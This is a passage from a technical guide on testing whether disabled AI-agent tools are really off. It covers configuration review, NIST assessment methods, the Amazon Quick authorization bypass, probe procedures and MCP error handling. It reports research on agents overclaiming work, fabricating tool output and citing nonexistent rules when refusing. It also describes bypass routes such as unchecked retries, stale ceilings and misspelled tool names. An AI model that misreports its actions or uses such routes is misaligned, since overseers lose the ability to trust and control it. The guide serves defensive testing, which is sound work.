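The result depends on how the dispatcher treats missing information. If it treats a missing cell as "allow" and a missing tier as 0, every caller can use `merge_accounts`, even with the ceiling at 0, so an operator who lowers the ceiling to stop destructive changes will leave a destructive tool available. If it treats a missing cell as "deny", nobody can use the tool until the developers fill in the matrix.

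Refusal is the safer default. A useful new tool will fail at first, and the developers may waste time finding out why, but they are likely to notice a tool that doesn't work and unlikely to notice one that works for too many agents. For the same reason, a missing tier should count as higher than any ceiling. If it counted as 3, the new tool would pass the tier check during normal operation, when the ceiling is also 3. The Model Context Protocol's defaults for tools without annotations are based on similar reasoning.

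Refusal by default doesn't help if the developers write a broad permission into the matrix. If the main agent's row allows every tool on the shop's server, the matrix permits `merge_accounts` as soon as it is registered. The shop would then depend entirely on the tier check.

### What a careful reader of the settings could have seen

Someone with the settings files, the matrix and the vendor's documentation could have found Eisele's mistake without ever examining the software's code or watching it run. The settings file contained the pattern `^write_file$`, and a list of Bob Shell's editing tools would have shown three others that the pattern didn't match. The reader would have had to compare the pattern with the list, since the pattern looks sensible on its own.

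Reading the configuration can also reveal the gaps that come from shared registries. It shows a missing `tools` list, an entry that admits all of a server's tools, or a tool without a tier. For Pan's four agents, a reader would have had to check the shared registry as well as each agent's own settings. When two Copilot commands overwrote each other, the saved configuration would presumably have shown that one server was still enabled.

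OpenClaw's unprotected Gateway address was harder to spot because the problem was a restriction that the software did not apply by default. A reader who knew about the address could have asked which tools it refused, but nothing in the settings would have prompted the question. With Strands, a reader who found AWS's warning could have checked the application's code to see whether it let outsiders supply structured messages.

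Even a careful check of the settings would not have revealed the order in which OpenClaw merged its tools, or that Copilot CLI ignored a sub-agent's tool list when the prompt was empty. It would not have revealed the AWS, Google and Vercel flaws before their disclosure either. If the two user reports about Copilot and Cursor are accurate, the settings in those cases also looked correct.

After a vendor publishes an advisory, the reader can compare the installed version with the fixed one, but CVE records can be wrong. The Hacker News found errors in both records for the Vercel flaws. One names the wrong package, and the other lists a fixed version that contradicts its own text. A version check also finds only flaws already reported. If the shop's own dispatcher never reads the new ceiling, no advisory will cover this, and the settings file will still show a 2.

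## What a configuration review can and cannot show

Reading a settings file is only one of the ways to check a control.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to such checks, Special Publication 800-53A. NIST (2022) announced the current fifth revision as a set of procedures for verifying that controls are in place, meet their objectives and achieve the desired outcomes. NIST's glossary entry for *assessment method*, which cites this revision, lists three methods: examine, interview and test.

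In NIST's definitions, to examine something is to check, inspect, review, observe, study or analyse it, and to test it is to exercise it under specified conditions and "compare actual with expected behavior". An interview is a discussion with the people involved. According to *800-53a*, a set of online notes on the guide, the thing assessed can be a document, hardware, software, an activity or a person.

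| Method | What an assessor might do in the shop |
|---|---|
| Examine | read the ceiling in the settings file and compare the tool registry with the matrix |
| Interview | ask the developers which programs can send requests to the dispatcher |
| Test | request the deletion of a dummy account with the ceiling at 2, then check whether the account still exists |

A configuration review is a form of examination in which a reviewer checks a control by reading its settings, policies or code. A direct probe is a test in which someone makes a harmless attempt to use a tool on the running system and judges the control by what happens.

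A NIST report on automated assessment, however, counts comparing a system's desired and actual state as a test. A script that read the current ceiling from the dispatcher's memory and compared it with the desired value of 2 would presumably qualify, even if it never requested a tool. So when an auditor reports that someone tested the ceiling, the shop should ask whether anyone tried to delete an account.

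According to NIST's glossary entry for *security control assessment*, an assessment should determine how far controls are correctly implemented, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. The 2 in the settings file is evidence only about the first, because the other two depend on what happens when a tool call arrives.

### The Amazon Quick case

Amazon Quick, an AWS service for analysing business data, includes AI chat agents. Administrators restrict its features through custom permissions, which AWS has promoted as a way to apply security policies uniformly across large organisations. AWS told customers in its documentation that they could "completely disable all chat agent functionality for users".

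Early in 2026 the security firm Fog Security found that this did not work. Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026) gives an account of the case, and the firm's own report is *QuickSight Authorization Bypass* (jcow, 2026). The test had four steps:

1. Fog Security created a permissions profile that denied all chat-agent capabilities and applied it to a whole Quick account.
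2. It created an ordinary user with no administrator rights and signed in as that user. Quick's web page was supposed to hide the menu for chat agents.
3. It bypassed the page and sent one harmless question, about mangoes, straight to the service behind it.
4. The chat agent gave a normal answer.

Quick had hidden the agents from the user, but the service did not check the user's permission when a chat message arrived. The shop would have the same flaw if `delete_account` were removed from the model's list of tools but the dispatcher still ran it.

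Fog Security repeated the test with fresh credentials, so an old session that had kept its earlier rights could not explain the answer. It also sent a search for agents under the same permissions, and the service refused it. Quick was therefore enforcing the profile for the search but not for the original request.

Administrators had no other control that could block chat while leaving the rest of Quick usable. AWS's general access policies do not cover Quick's chat agents. AWS also creates a default agent whenever a customer activates the service, so users could reach an agent even if the administrator had never built one.

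Fog Security reported the problem on 4 March 2026. AWS deployed a fix to the first regions on 11 March and to the rest by 12 March. After the fix, the same request failed with the error code `AGENT_ACCESS_DENIED`.

AWS rated the severity as "none", published no advisory and did not notify customers. In a comment that Help Net Security added in May, AWS said that no customer data had been at risk and that customers did not need to do anything. Jason Kao, Fog Security's founder, disputes the rating and argues that AWS should have told customers, because administrators had relied on a restriction that did not work.

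AWS has a reasonable case about data. Kao saw no access across accounts, and according to the AWS documentation that jcow cites, the default agent's access to a company's data depends on the user's own permissions. But some administrators may have switched off chat to comply with a rule about the use of AI, and for them the control failed even if nobody saw a document they shouldn't have. A rating of "none" is hard to defend for that failure. Those administrators' settings were correct and they had no advisory to look up, so only a test like Fog Security's would have revealed the problem.

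In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that if one provider supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agents and the security controls, its customers still need ways to test whether those controls work as intended.

### The argument for direct probes

The case for probing can be set out in five steps:

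1. The claim that a tier is disabled is a claim about behaviour, that is, about what happens when something calls its tools.
2. A setting changes behaviour only through code that reads the setting and acts on it.
3. That code may ignore the setting, or apply it to some requests and not to others.
4. The same settings are therefore compatible with a tool that is off and with a tool that still runs.
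5. So the settings alone cannot establish that the tier is disabled.

Amazon Quick illustrates the third and fourth steps well. The fix changed AWS's code, and no customer had to change a profile. With the same settings, the same question got a normal answer at the start of March and a refusal two weeks later. The OpenClaw flaw CVE-2026-44998 also supports the third step, because the program added some tools after it had applied the operator's policy.

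Most software probably applies most of its settings, so an operator who finds the ceiling set to 2 has some reason to expect that tier 3 is off. But that confidence comes from what the operator already believed about the code. Suppose the shop's developers are 90% sure that the dispatcher applies the ceiling to chat sessions. When they find a 2 in the file, they remain 90% sure, because the file would contain a 2 whether or not the dispatcher applied the ceiling.

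A probe can change that figure. Suppose the dispatcher always refuses the probe if the ceiling works, and that if the ceiling does not work, the probe still fails 5% of the time for some unrelated reason, such as a network fault. After one failed call, the developers' confidence should be:

**0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05) ≈ 99.4%**

If the probe's deletion attempt failed half the time even when the tool was on, a failed attempt would raise the developers' confidence that the tool is off to only about 94.7%. The probe's value therefore depends on evidence that it can detect a working tool. If the deletion succeeds, the developers know that the ceiling has failed, whatever they believed before.

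### Objections

A configuration review can cover every rule, while a probe tests only the path that someone tries. AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick* lists six paths by which Quick's assistant can have effects outside the service, including connectors to other companies' products, tools on remote MCP servers, web searches and code that runs on a user's computer. A reviewer can check the settings for all six in one sitting.

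Fog Security's results show that a tester could easily have chosen a test that didn't reveal whether the restriction worked. A tester who tried only the search for agents would have been refused and concluded that the restriction worked. Signing in as a Reader, Quick's most limited role, would have revealed nothing about the profile, because that role has no access to chat agents anyway.

This objection is right about coverage, but the settings still don't prove that the tier is off, because the code may not apply a rule that the reviewer has read. The two methods also work well together, since a review can list the paths to probe and interviews can add any that nobody wrote down, such as an old reporting program that still holds a credential. For the shop's tier 3, a tester can try all eight combinations of tool and entry point but not every argument or sequence of calls, so eight refusals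 would leave some doubt. One successful deletion would prove that the tier is not off, because the definition of a disabled tier allows no exceptions.

Probes can also do damage, because a request to delete an account will delete it if the ceiling has failed. Testers can usually avoid harm by choosing a harmless target, such as an account created for the test or, in Fog Security's case, a question about fruit. They can also review the configuration first. If the settings file contains a 3, the operator already knows something is wrong and has no reason to send the probe yet.

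If a tool has no harmless version, the shop may prefer to probe a copy of its system. The copy may have different settings or credentials, so a refusal there is weaker evidence. It may also be less isolated than its owners think. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that misconfigured test environments had let its models reach the real systems of three organisations, and acknowledged that carefully checking every internet access path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Before probing a copy, the shop should confirm that it cannot reach the live customer database or the payment company.

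A refusal today is good evidence about tomorrow if nobody changes the system in between, so a third objection, that a pass today is no evidence about tomorrow, is overstated. But systems do change, and a customer may not know when. AWS's fix reached Quick's regions on different days, so on 11 March a probe's result in one region might not have held in another.

A review also goes out of date, which is harder to notice because the settings file can stay the same. After an update, the harness could stop applying the settings, yet an operator who finds the file identical to last month's may feel reassured. Repeating the probe after the update would reveal the change.

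The best alternative to a probe is to analyse the code. The argument above concerns settings, and a reviewer who also reads the dispatcher's code can see whether it applies them. For some faults this works better than probing. Suppose the shop's dispatcher contained these lines:

```python
def dispatch(call):
    if call.is_retry:
        return run(call)          # skips the check
    if tier(call.tool) > ceiling:
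        return refuse(call)
    return run(call)
```

The developer may have reasoned that a retried call had already passed the check. But if a deletion timed out while the ceiling was 3, and the harness retried it after the operator lowered the ceiling to 2, the retry would delete the account. A competent reader would find this fault in a minute, but a tester who sent only new `delete_account` requests would report that the tier was off, because the dispatcher would refuse those requests from any of the four entry points.

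A formal proof would show that no input can make the program run a tool above the ceiling, which no number of probes can do. The dispatcher's rule is simple enough that such a proof may be practical for the shop.

But both methods require the source code, which customers of a service like Quick do not have, and both depend on assumptions about the running system. A proof about the dispatcher applies only if the shop has installed the version that was analysed, `ceiling` holds the value from the settings file, and no other program can reach the deletion code. If the dispatcher reads the file only when it starts and nobody has restarted it, the proof may be sound while the ceiling in memory is still 3. A single probe would reveal this. The shop should both analyse and probe its own dispatcher, but for a vendor's service a probe may be the only independent check.

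### Faults that a probe is likely to miss

A probe compares the system with the tester's expectations, which usually come from the matrix. If the matrix is incomplete, the probes will be too. A tester who works through the shop's matrix will never try `merge_accounts`, which the developers registered without adding it to the matrix. A reviewer who compares the registry with the matrix will see that the registry has nine tools and the matrix has eight.

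Probes also cannot show that a rule is too broad until the extra breadth has an effect. If a rule lets the main agent use every tool on the shop's server, every probe gives the expected result until the developers add a ninth tool.

Cloud permissions often have this problem. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, examined an AWS toolkit for deploying agents on its AgentCore service. The toolkit automatically created roles with broad privileges across a customer's AWS account, instead of limiting them to the resources an agent needed. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that excessive default permissions in AgentCore persisted until at least September 2026. An agent might never use the extra privileges in ordinary work, so a team that tested only whether its agent did its job would have had no reason to notice them.

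Software can do part of a configuration review. IAMTrail's *AmazonQuickSuiteAccessPolicy* (2026) is an automated assessment of one of AWS's ready-made access policies for Quick. It rates the policy as high risk, mainly because the policy grants two actions that can change identities and their permissions, on any resource and without conditions. The assessment includes a warning that it covers only the policy document, and that other controls in a customer's account determine which actions succeed. The rating therefore shows what the policy may allow, and a customer would have to test whether anyone can do it.

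A review can find a problem before there is anything to probe. Until August 2026, every new AI capability in Quick was available to all users on release, and administrators could restrict it only afterwards. In *Amazon Quick adds deny by default for custom permissions* (2026), AWS announced a setting that blocks new capabilities until an administrator allows them. The setting applies only to permission profiles where an administrator has turned it on. A reviewer can find the profiles that lack it today, but a tester has to wait for AWS to release a new capability. Given what happened in March, an administrator should still probe the first new capability that the setting is supposed to block.

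A working control can also hide a fault in another control. Suppose someone mistakenly entered "allow" for `issue_refund` in the nightly job's row of the matrix. With the ceiling at 2, the dispatcher refuses the job's refund requests, so every probe passes. When the operator raises the ceiling to 3 again, the job can issue refunds overnight with nobody watching. Someone reading the matrix would see the wrong entry immediately, but a tester could find it on the live system only by raising the ceiling, which would turn on the tools that the operator had switched off.

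## How to probe whether a tool is off

The shop's tester can safely turn tier 3 on by doing most of the probing on a copy of the system. The copy runs the same version of the harness with the same settings, but it has its own customer database and mail account. It connects to the payment company's test service, where refunds move no money. Since a refusal on a copy is weaker evidence, the tester finishes with a few probes on the live system, using dummy records.

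### The procedure

1. List the tools in the dispatcher's running registry, not those in the matrix. A `tools/list` request is no substitute, because a server may run a tool that it doesn't list. If the registry contains a tool that the matrix lacks, such as `merge_accounts`, add it to the probes.
2. Prepare a harmless call for each tool, and decide which effect would show that the tool ran.
3. On the copy, set every cell of the matrix to "allow" and the ceiling to 3.
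4. Run the positive control. Send every call through every entry point, confirm that each has its effect, and note how long the effect takes to appear.
5. Lower the ceiling to 2 in the way the operator would, by editing the settings file.
6. Send the same calls through every entry point again.
7. Look for each effect in the system that the tool acts on, as well as reading the reply. Wait several times as long as the effect took in step 4.
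8. Record the versions of the harness and the settings, the time, the entry point, the credential, the arguments, the reply and the effect.
9. Raise the ceiling to 3 and repeat the positive control for the tier 3 tools.
10. Remove the dummy data and restore the copy's real matrix. Then send the tier 3 calls through every entry point of the live system, with its ceiling at 2.

Step 3 is needed because the real matrix denies the summarizing sub-agent seven of the eight tools at any ceiling. With that row in place, the positive control would fail, and a later refusal wouldn't show whether the ceiling had worked. Step 9 deals with outages, because if the copy's database had gone down just after step 4, every deletion in step 6 would have failed for that reason alone.

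If the shop doesn't want to raise the ceiling on the live system just to run a positive control, the best evidence on the live system is a refusal that names the ceiling, together with the positive control on the copy.

The tester could use these calls:

| Tool | Harmless call | Effect to look for |
|---|---|---|
| `search_help` | a search for a test article that contains a random code | the code comes back |
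| `read_ticket` | a dummy ticket that contains a random code | the code comes back |
| `add_note` | a note on the dummy ticket | the note is in the ticket database |
| `update_record` | a new address for a dummy customer | the address is in the customer database |
| `send_email` | a message to a test mailbox | the message arrives |
| `run_script` | a program that writes a random code to an empty folder | the file is there |
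| `issue_refund` | a £1 refund on a test payment | the refund is in the payment company's records |
| `delete_account` | a dummy customer's number | the account is gone from the database |

The random codes matter most for the two tools that only return information, because a model can invent a plausible complaint but can't guess the code.

Each probe also needs fresh records and a new request identifier. The positive control deletes its dummy account, so a second request with the same customer number would fail even if the tool were still on. *AgentEval* (2026) tests agents on tasks that change stored data, and two of its 32 runs stopped because an agent had reused a request key with different parameters.

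*AgentEval* checks for effects by comparing digests, short fingerprints computed from the stored data, from before and after a request. In one run, `alice` sent a request that named `audit` as the person resolving the matter. The test system refused the request, and the two digests were identical. The shop can compare digests on the copy, where nothing else is changing the database. On the live system, customers' orders would also change the digest, so the tester has to check the dummy records directly.

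The agent's own report can't replace this check. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests of coding agents in workspaces where a planted file took the place of a genuine software module. An agent running on GLM-5.3 claimed that the file had never run, but the audit log showed 19 executions. The planted code ran in 62 trials, and the agents' final reports mentioned the security problem in only 13 of them.

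Newer models also overstate what they have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files, then compared their final responses with the recorded tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 80.4% of those runs its response was misleading about the unopened files. Another study, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), gives the example of an agent that reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but not run them.

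### Reading the results

Most failed calls look alike to someone who only wants to know whether the account survived. They are quite different as evidence.

| Result | What may have happened | Does it show that the tool is off? |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal that names the ceiling | The dispatcher applied the ceiling. | Yes, for that route, if the effect is also missing. |
| "Unknown tool" | The registry lacks the tool, or the tester used the wrong name or server. | Yes, for that registry, if the same name worked in the positive control. |
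| Invalid arguments | The harness rejected the arguments before it checked permission. | No. |
| Timeout | The tool may have finished, may still be running or may never have started. | No. |
| Missing or rejected credential | The tester's credential failed, or the tool ran and the database rejected its login. | No in the first case. In the second, the login is what stopped the deletion, not the ceiling. |
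| Rate limit | The tester sent too many probes too quickly. | No. |
| Request for approval | The call is waiting for a person. | No. The tester should approve it and look for the effect. |
| Success, but no effect | The effect may be late, or the reply may be wrong. | Not until the tester knows why. |

The arguments in a probe have to be both harmless and valid. A tester who picks an obviously fake customer number to be safe can easily be misled, because the harness may reject the call before it checks permission. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, sensibly recommends checking a call's name and arguments first, since a permission check can't apply to a tool that doesn't exist. But if customer numbers must be digits, such a harness would reject a request to delete customer "TEST" at the first check, before it applies the ceiling.

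The form of an error only partly shows why a call failed. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a call to an unknown tool produces a protocol error, with the code -32602 in the specification's example, while a bad argument produces an ordinary result marked `isError: true`. The maintainers moved bad arguments out of the protocol errors in an earlier revision, so an older server may still use a protocol error for both. In the protocol's TypeScript toolkit, nearly every exception in a tool's code also becomes an `isError: true` result, with the exception's message as its text. If the shop's developers put the ceiling check inside the tool's code, a refusal and a database outage would have the same form. It would be better for the dispatcher to return its own code, such as `TIER_DISABLED`, and log it.

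A timeout is the most dangerous result to misread, because the tool may still have run. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a client that receives no response within its time limit should cancel the request and stop waiting. But the protocol's Ruby toolkit does not forcibly stop a tool's code when a cancellation arrives. The code has to check for the cancellation and stop itself, and if it finishes afterwards, the server withholds the response. A tester probing an account-deletion tool could therefore see only a timeout even though the tool had deleted the account.

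The tester should also record which server answered. Iyer offered ten models a merged list of tools from several MCP servers and counted 154 faulty calls. In 62 of them, a less trusted server offered a tool with the same name as a more trusted server's tool, and in 52, equally trusted servers shared the name. If two of the shop's servers offered `delete_account`, an "Unknown tool" error from one would not show that the tool was off on the other.

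### Asking the model and calling the dispatcher

To probe a tool, the tester can ask the agent, in ordinary words, to delete a dummy customer's account. This tests the whole chain, from the list of tools the model receives to the database, and most closely resembles what a customer or an attacker would do. The tester can also send the `delete_account` call directly to the dispatcher to test whether the harness enforces the ceiling.

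Asking a model to call a tool may not show whether the tool is off, because the model may decline. Iyer gave each of ten models 60 prompts designed to provoke faulty tool calls. When the models used an interface that held them to a fixed format for each listed tool, Claude Opus 4.8 made no call on 70% of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made none on 75%. Neither made a faulty call, but much of that was because they often made no call. When the models instead wrote their calls as free text for a program to interpret, nearly all of them stopped declining, and calls to invented tools rose from 3 to 34 across the ten models.

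Iyer also found that these prompts almost never led a model to call a real tool that was missing from its list. The shop needs to test that call, because a hidden tool may still run. If the tester asks for a deletion and the agent refuses, the dispatcher may not have received a call, so the test may not show whether it would block one.

The agent may also give a false reason. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made a model call tools that returned nothing usable, then judged whether its answer was honest about the failure. Most of the tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash. When instructed to base its answers on the tool's output, the model answered dishonestly in 97 of 688 cases, nearly always by presenting a value the tool hadn't supplied. With a neutral prompt, 70 answers were dishonest, and 12 of those were refusals that blamed a rule or limitation that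 didn't exist. An agent may therefore say "I'm not allowed to do that" when its tool has simply broken.

Sethi and colleagues' results also bear on how the dispatcher should word a refusal. With the first prompt, the model was never dishonest when the tool's result had an error status, but it was dishonest 45.3% of the time when the result had a success status and a blacked-out value. If the shop's dispatcher answered a blocked deletion with an empty success message, the agent might well tell the customer that her account had been deleted.

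Models can even claim to have used tools that they never had. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models no tools and asked them questions that each required a particular one. The share of answers containing an invented tool or invented tool output ranged from 4.1% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode off to 96.3% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate a reasoning model. These are small open models from 2025, so the rates may not apply to the shop's agent. User complaints show that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory, but not how often. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted user reports of agent failures and found 204 in which an agent misdescribed its tools or abilities, including one about whether it could send email.

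A tester can call a tool directly, so the result doesn't depend on whether a model decides to make the call. But a direct call may skip a layer that the agent's calls pass through. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a permission system that intercepts a model's tool requests inside the client software and sends them to a gateway for a decision. It doesn't cover calls that a program makes without that client. A tester who called the tools directly would see a deletion go through, even if the gateway would have blocked the same request from the agent. That result still matters because any other program that can reach the tools could do the same, but it is little evidence of what happens in the agent's normal runs.

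AEGIS also gives more weight to a call's contents than to the tool's name, so a harmless probe may pass where a harmful call would be blocked. If the shop is testing only the tier ceiling, it can still use dummy records, because the ceiling shouldn't depend on the call's arguments.

Replacing the model in the harness with a short script that always returns the same tool request solves part of the problem. In the chat session, the sub-agent and the nightly job, the script sends the exact call along the route a real one would take, including any permission layer. The direct API request doesn't need the script.

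The stand-in can't show what the real model would try after a refusal. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed the tools that a set of tasks seemed to need and tested whether agents would recognise the task as impossible and stop. People checked 283 of the altered tasks and confirmed that over 94% were infeasible. In some of the others, the remaining tools may still have been enough to complete the task. The shop's agent has `run_script`, so some of the tester's requests should invite it to use a script, a signed-in browser or any other route on the list that Greenberg recommends drawing up for each action.

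If the direct call fails but the agent still deletes the account, it has probably found another route. If the direct call succeeds but the agent never deletes anything, the tool may be hidden, the model may be declining, or a layer above the dispatcher may be blocking the call. In that case, the tier is not off by the working definition.

### The shop's 32 cells

The shop's 32 combinations of tool and entry point need 64 probes, half with tier 3 on and half with it off. The tester uses the stand-in for the first three entry points. For the fourth, the tester sends a direct request with the main agent's credential, because the billing software is exempt from the ceiling and its refunds should still work.

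With the ceiling at 3, all 32 calls have their effect. With the ceiling at 2, the results are:

| Tool (tier) | Chat session | Sub-agent | Scheduled job | Direct API request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_help` (0) | ran | ran | ran | ran |
| `read_ticket` (0) | ran | ran | ran | ran |
| `add_note` (1) | ran | ran | ran | ran |
| `update_record` (1) | ran | ran | ran | ran |
| `send_email` (2) | ran | ran | ran | ran |
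| `run_script` (2) | ran | ran | ran | ran |
| `issue_refund` (3) | refused | refused | **ran** | refused |
| `delete_account` (3) | refused | refused | **ran** | refused |

The ceiling should have left 24 working cells, but 26 work. A tester who tried only the chat session would have reported that tier 3 was off.

The developers find that a separate program runs the scheduled job. It reads the settings file only when it starts, and it had started while the ceiling was 3. When they restart it, it refuses both calls. This confirms the cause but doesn't fix the problem, because the live program may run for weeks between restarts. They change it to look up the current ceiling before every call. The tester then raises and lowers the ceiling without restarting anything and repeats both probes.

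On the live system, all eight tier 3 probes had failed even before this repair because the matrix denies both tools to the nightly job, so tier 3 was off there by the working definition. But only the matrix was stopping the job, and one wrong entry would have let it issue refunds even with the ceiling at 2. Only the round on the copy, with every cell set to "allow", could have shown that the ceiling wasn't restricting the job.

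### How many trials are enough

One trial says little when a model is involved, because the same request may lead to a tool call one time and a refusal the next. Suppose the tester asks the agent to delete an account *n* times, in independent trials, and no account disappears. If each trial has a probability *p* of ending in a deletion, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

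**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on *p* |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

After sixty clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be about 5%. That may be tolerable for accidents but not for attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. At 5% per attempt, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

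The bound also applies only to requests like the ones the tester made, so sixty copies of one polite sentence show only how the agent responds to that sentence. The tester should vary the wording, plant hostile instructions in dummy tickets, and start a new session for each trial so that an earlier refusal doesn't influence the next answer.

The upper bound on the failure rate also depends on what counts as a trial. In Iyer's test, Claude Opus 4.8 made no faulty calls on 60 prompts, which puts the upper bound at about 5% per prompt. But it made only about 18 calls, so the bound per call is about 15%. If the shop's agent declines all 60 requests without calling `delete_account`, nothing reaches the dispatcher, and the tester learns only about the model. The dispatcher's log shows how many calls it received.

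Direct calls need fewer repeats. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same call under the same conditions, so 60 identical calls are hardly better than one. If the dispatcher skips the ceiling check for retried calls, it will refuse all 60 new requests and then run the first retry. The tester's time is better spent on different paths, such as:

- a retry after a timeout
- a call in a conversation that the harness has saved and reopened
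- several tool calls in a single model response
- the tool's name with a server prefix, different capitals or a misspelling

Iyer tested a router that matches any name within one character of a registered tool, and it let through about a third of the calls to invented tools. If the shop had such a router behind its ceiling check, a call to `delete_acount` might pass the check because that name has no tier, and then delete the account.

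Repeating the call helps when several copies of the dispatcher share the work. If one of three copies still has the old ceiling and requests go to them at random, eight calls will all miss the faulty copy about 4% of the time. Sending one call to each copy by name is quicker, if the network allows it.

### Calls in progress when the switch changes

An operator who lowers the risk-tier ceiling at 14:00 needs to know how late a refund or deletion could still happen. Probes that start after 14:00 in new sessions won't show this.

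Some calls may be waiting for approval when the ceiling falls. AEGIS, for example, holds a high-risk call for up to five minutes while a reviewer decides. The tester can reproduce this on the copy with the real matrix in place. With the ceiling at 3, the stand-in requests the deletion of a dummy account in the chat session. The tester lowers the ceiling while the request is waiting and then approves it, and the account should still exist afterward.

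Other calls will already have passed the check, and lowering the ceiling doesn't stop a tool that is already running. Cancelling may not help either, since a draft of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification allowed a server to ignore a cancellation if it had already finished the work. Under an MCP extension for long jobs, a server may also answer a tool call with a task handle, a reference that the client uses to collect the result later, so the work can long outlast the original request. According to PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear*, the maintainers removed the method for listing tasks from the new version, so the shop's harness would have to keep its own record of handles to know what was still running.

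To test whether lowering the ceiling stops a call that is already running, the developers can add a 30-second delay to the test copy's `delete_account` code, just before it contacts the database. The tester starts a deletion, lowers the ceiling after five seconds and waits. If the account disappears, the switch may still work for new calls, but the operator can't treat the tier as off until the running calls have finished. The developers could shorten that period by making the tool check the ceiling again immediately before the deletion.

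Sessions that were open before the change need their own probes, because a harness may fix an agent's tools when the session starts. The model's list of tools may also be out of date, because a client may keep using a stored copy until it expires or the server announces a change. By default, the Model Context Protocol toolkit for Python marks every list as immediately stale, but a client may ignore the mark. An old list does no harm if the dispatcher refuses the call. It may improve the test, because the model can still see `delete_account` and is more likely to request it.

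Stored credentials matter most if the shop switches the tool off by revoking its database login. Many databases check a login only when a program connects, so a connection that was already open may keep working. Likewise, a service that checks only an access token's signature and expiry time may accept the token until it expires, so if tokens last an hour, a tool switched off at 14:00 may keep working until 15:00. A tester who opens a new connection after the revocation will be rejected and may conclude that the tool is off, while the running tool can still delete accounts over its old connection. The tester should run the tool once before the revocation, leave it running, and try it again afterwards. If it still works over an old connection, the operator has to close the open connections.

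## Confirming that essential tools still work

A tester has to check the essential tools, which the agent must keep when higher tiers are off, as well as the disabled ones. Suppose the shop's operator lowers the ceiling to 1 and a bug makes the dispatcher refuse every call. Every probe of `send_email`, `run_script`, `issue_refund` and `delete_account` fails, as it should, so a tester who checks only the disabled tools reports that the switch works, even though the agent can no longer read a ticket.

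A positive control doesn't confirm that essential tools still work, because it shows that a tool works before the operator lowers the ceiling, and lowering the ceiling may break the tool. SafeHarness counts any meaningful response as a completed task, so its task-completion figures would not reveal a broken tool either.

### Counting the four outcomes

The tester runs this round on the copy of the system with its real matrix in place. Setting every cell to "allow" helped isolate the ceiling, but here it would hide a permission that somebody forgot to grant.

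With tiers 2 and 3 off, the real matrix leaves four tools available to the chat session, one to the sub-agent, three to the nightly job and four to direct requests, which the tester sends with the main agent's credential. So 12 of the 32 combinations of tool and entry point should work and 20 should not. The table compares this intended result with two useless dispatchers and with the shop's first run.

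| Outcome | Intended | Dispatcher refuses everything | Dispatcher runs everything | Shop's first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off and should be off | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| On and should be off | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| On and should be on | 12 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Off and should be on | 0 | 12 | 0 | 2 |

A single score would be misleading, because the dispatcher that refuses everything gets 20 of 32 combinations right (62.5%) even though the agent can do nothing. The shop should report separately that 20 of 20 disabled combinations are off and that 10 of 12 essential ones work. Both failures involve `update_record`, which worked through every entry point when the ceiling was 2.

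The tester adds a call that isn't in the table, a refund request from the billing software. This request should still succeed because the ceiling doesn't apply to it.

A single failed call to an essential tool proves little, because the network may have dropped the request. The tester should repeat the call, then raise the ceiling and try again. If the tool fails every time with the ceiling at 1 and works every time with it at 2, the ceiling is probably the cause.

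### Saxton's search tool

In *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing*, Saxton (2026) describes an essential tool that was off when he believed it was on. He runs several agents at home, and in September 2026 he built them a new search tool and planned a two-week trial. The agents would run the same searches on the first and fourteenth days, and he would compare the results.

His checks before the trial all passed. Every agent's file listed the new tool, and the agents had instructions to prefer it and use the old search tool if they had to. He also called the new service directly with the kind of question an agent would ask, and it answered correctly.

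On the first day, Saxton ran one job the way his jobs normally run, on a schedule and with only a scheduled job's permissions. The system refused the agent's call to the new tool because the tool was missing from every allow list. Saxton had added his other new tools to the lists as he built them, but he built this one last and never added it.

The old tool was on the lists, so the agents would have used it after each refusal and produced normal-looking output. Only a line in each transcript would have shown the switch. After two weeks, Saxton's comparison would have shown a perfect match because both sets of results would have come from the old tool.

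He fixed the fault by adding one line to the permissions, then reran the job and got results from the new tool. His direct call had succeeded because it bypassed the permission layer. The tool's name in the agents' files didn't prove that the agents could use it either, because naming a tool and permitting its use were separate settings. Copilot CLI has a similar separation, and one GitHub example combines `--available-tools` with `--allow-tool`, which permits a tool's use.

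Saxton concludes that the agent itself must make the test call, started the same way and with the same permissions as in real use. An interactive session, a sub-agent and a scheduled job may each have different permissions, so a pass in one is not evidence that the tool works in the other two.

This is one practitioner's account of a home system. He doesn't name the tools or agents involved, so nobody else can check it, and one case can't show how common the fault is. But the same fault could plausibly occur in any harness where a direct call skips the permission check. In such a harness, a successful direct call is weak evidence that the agent can use the tool.

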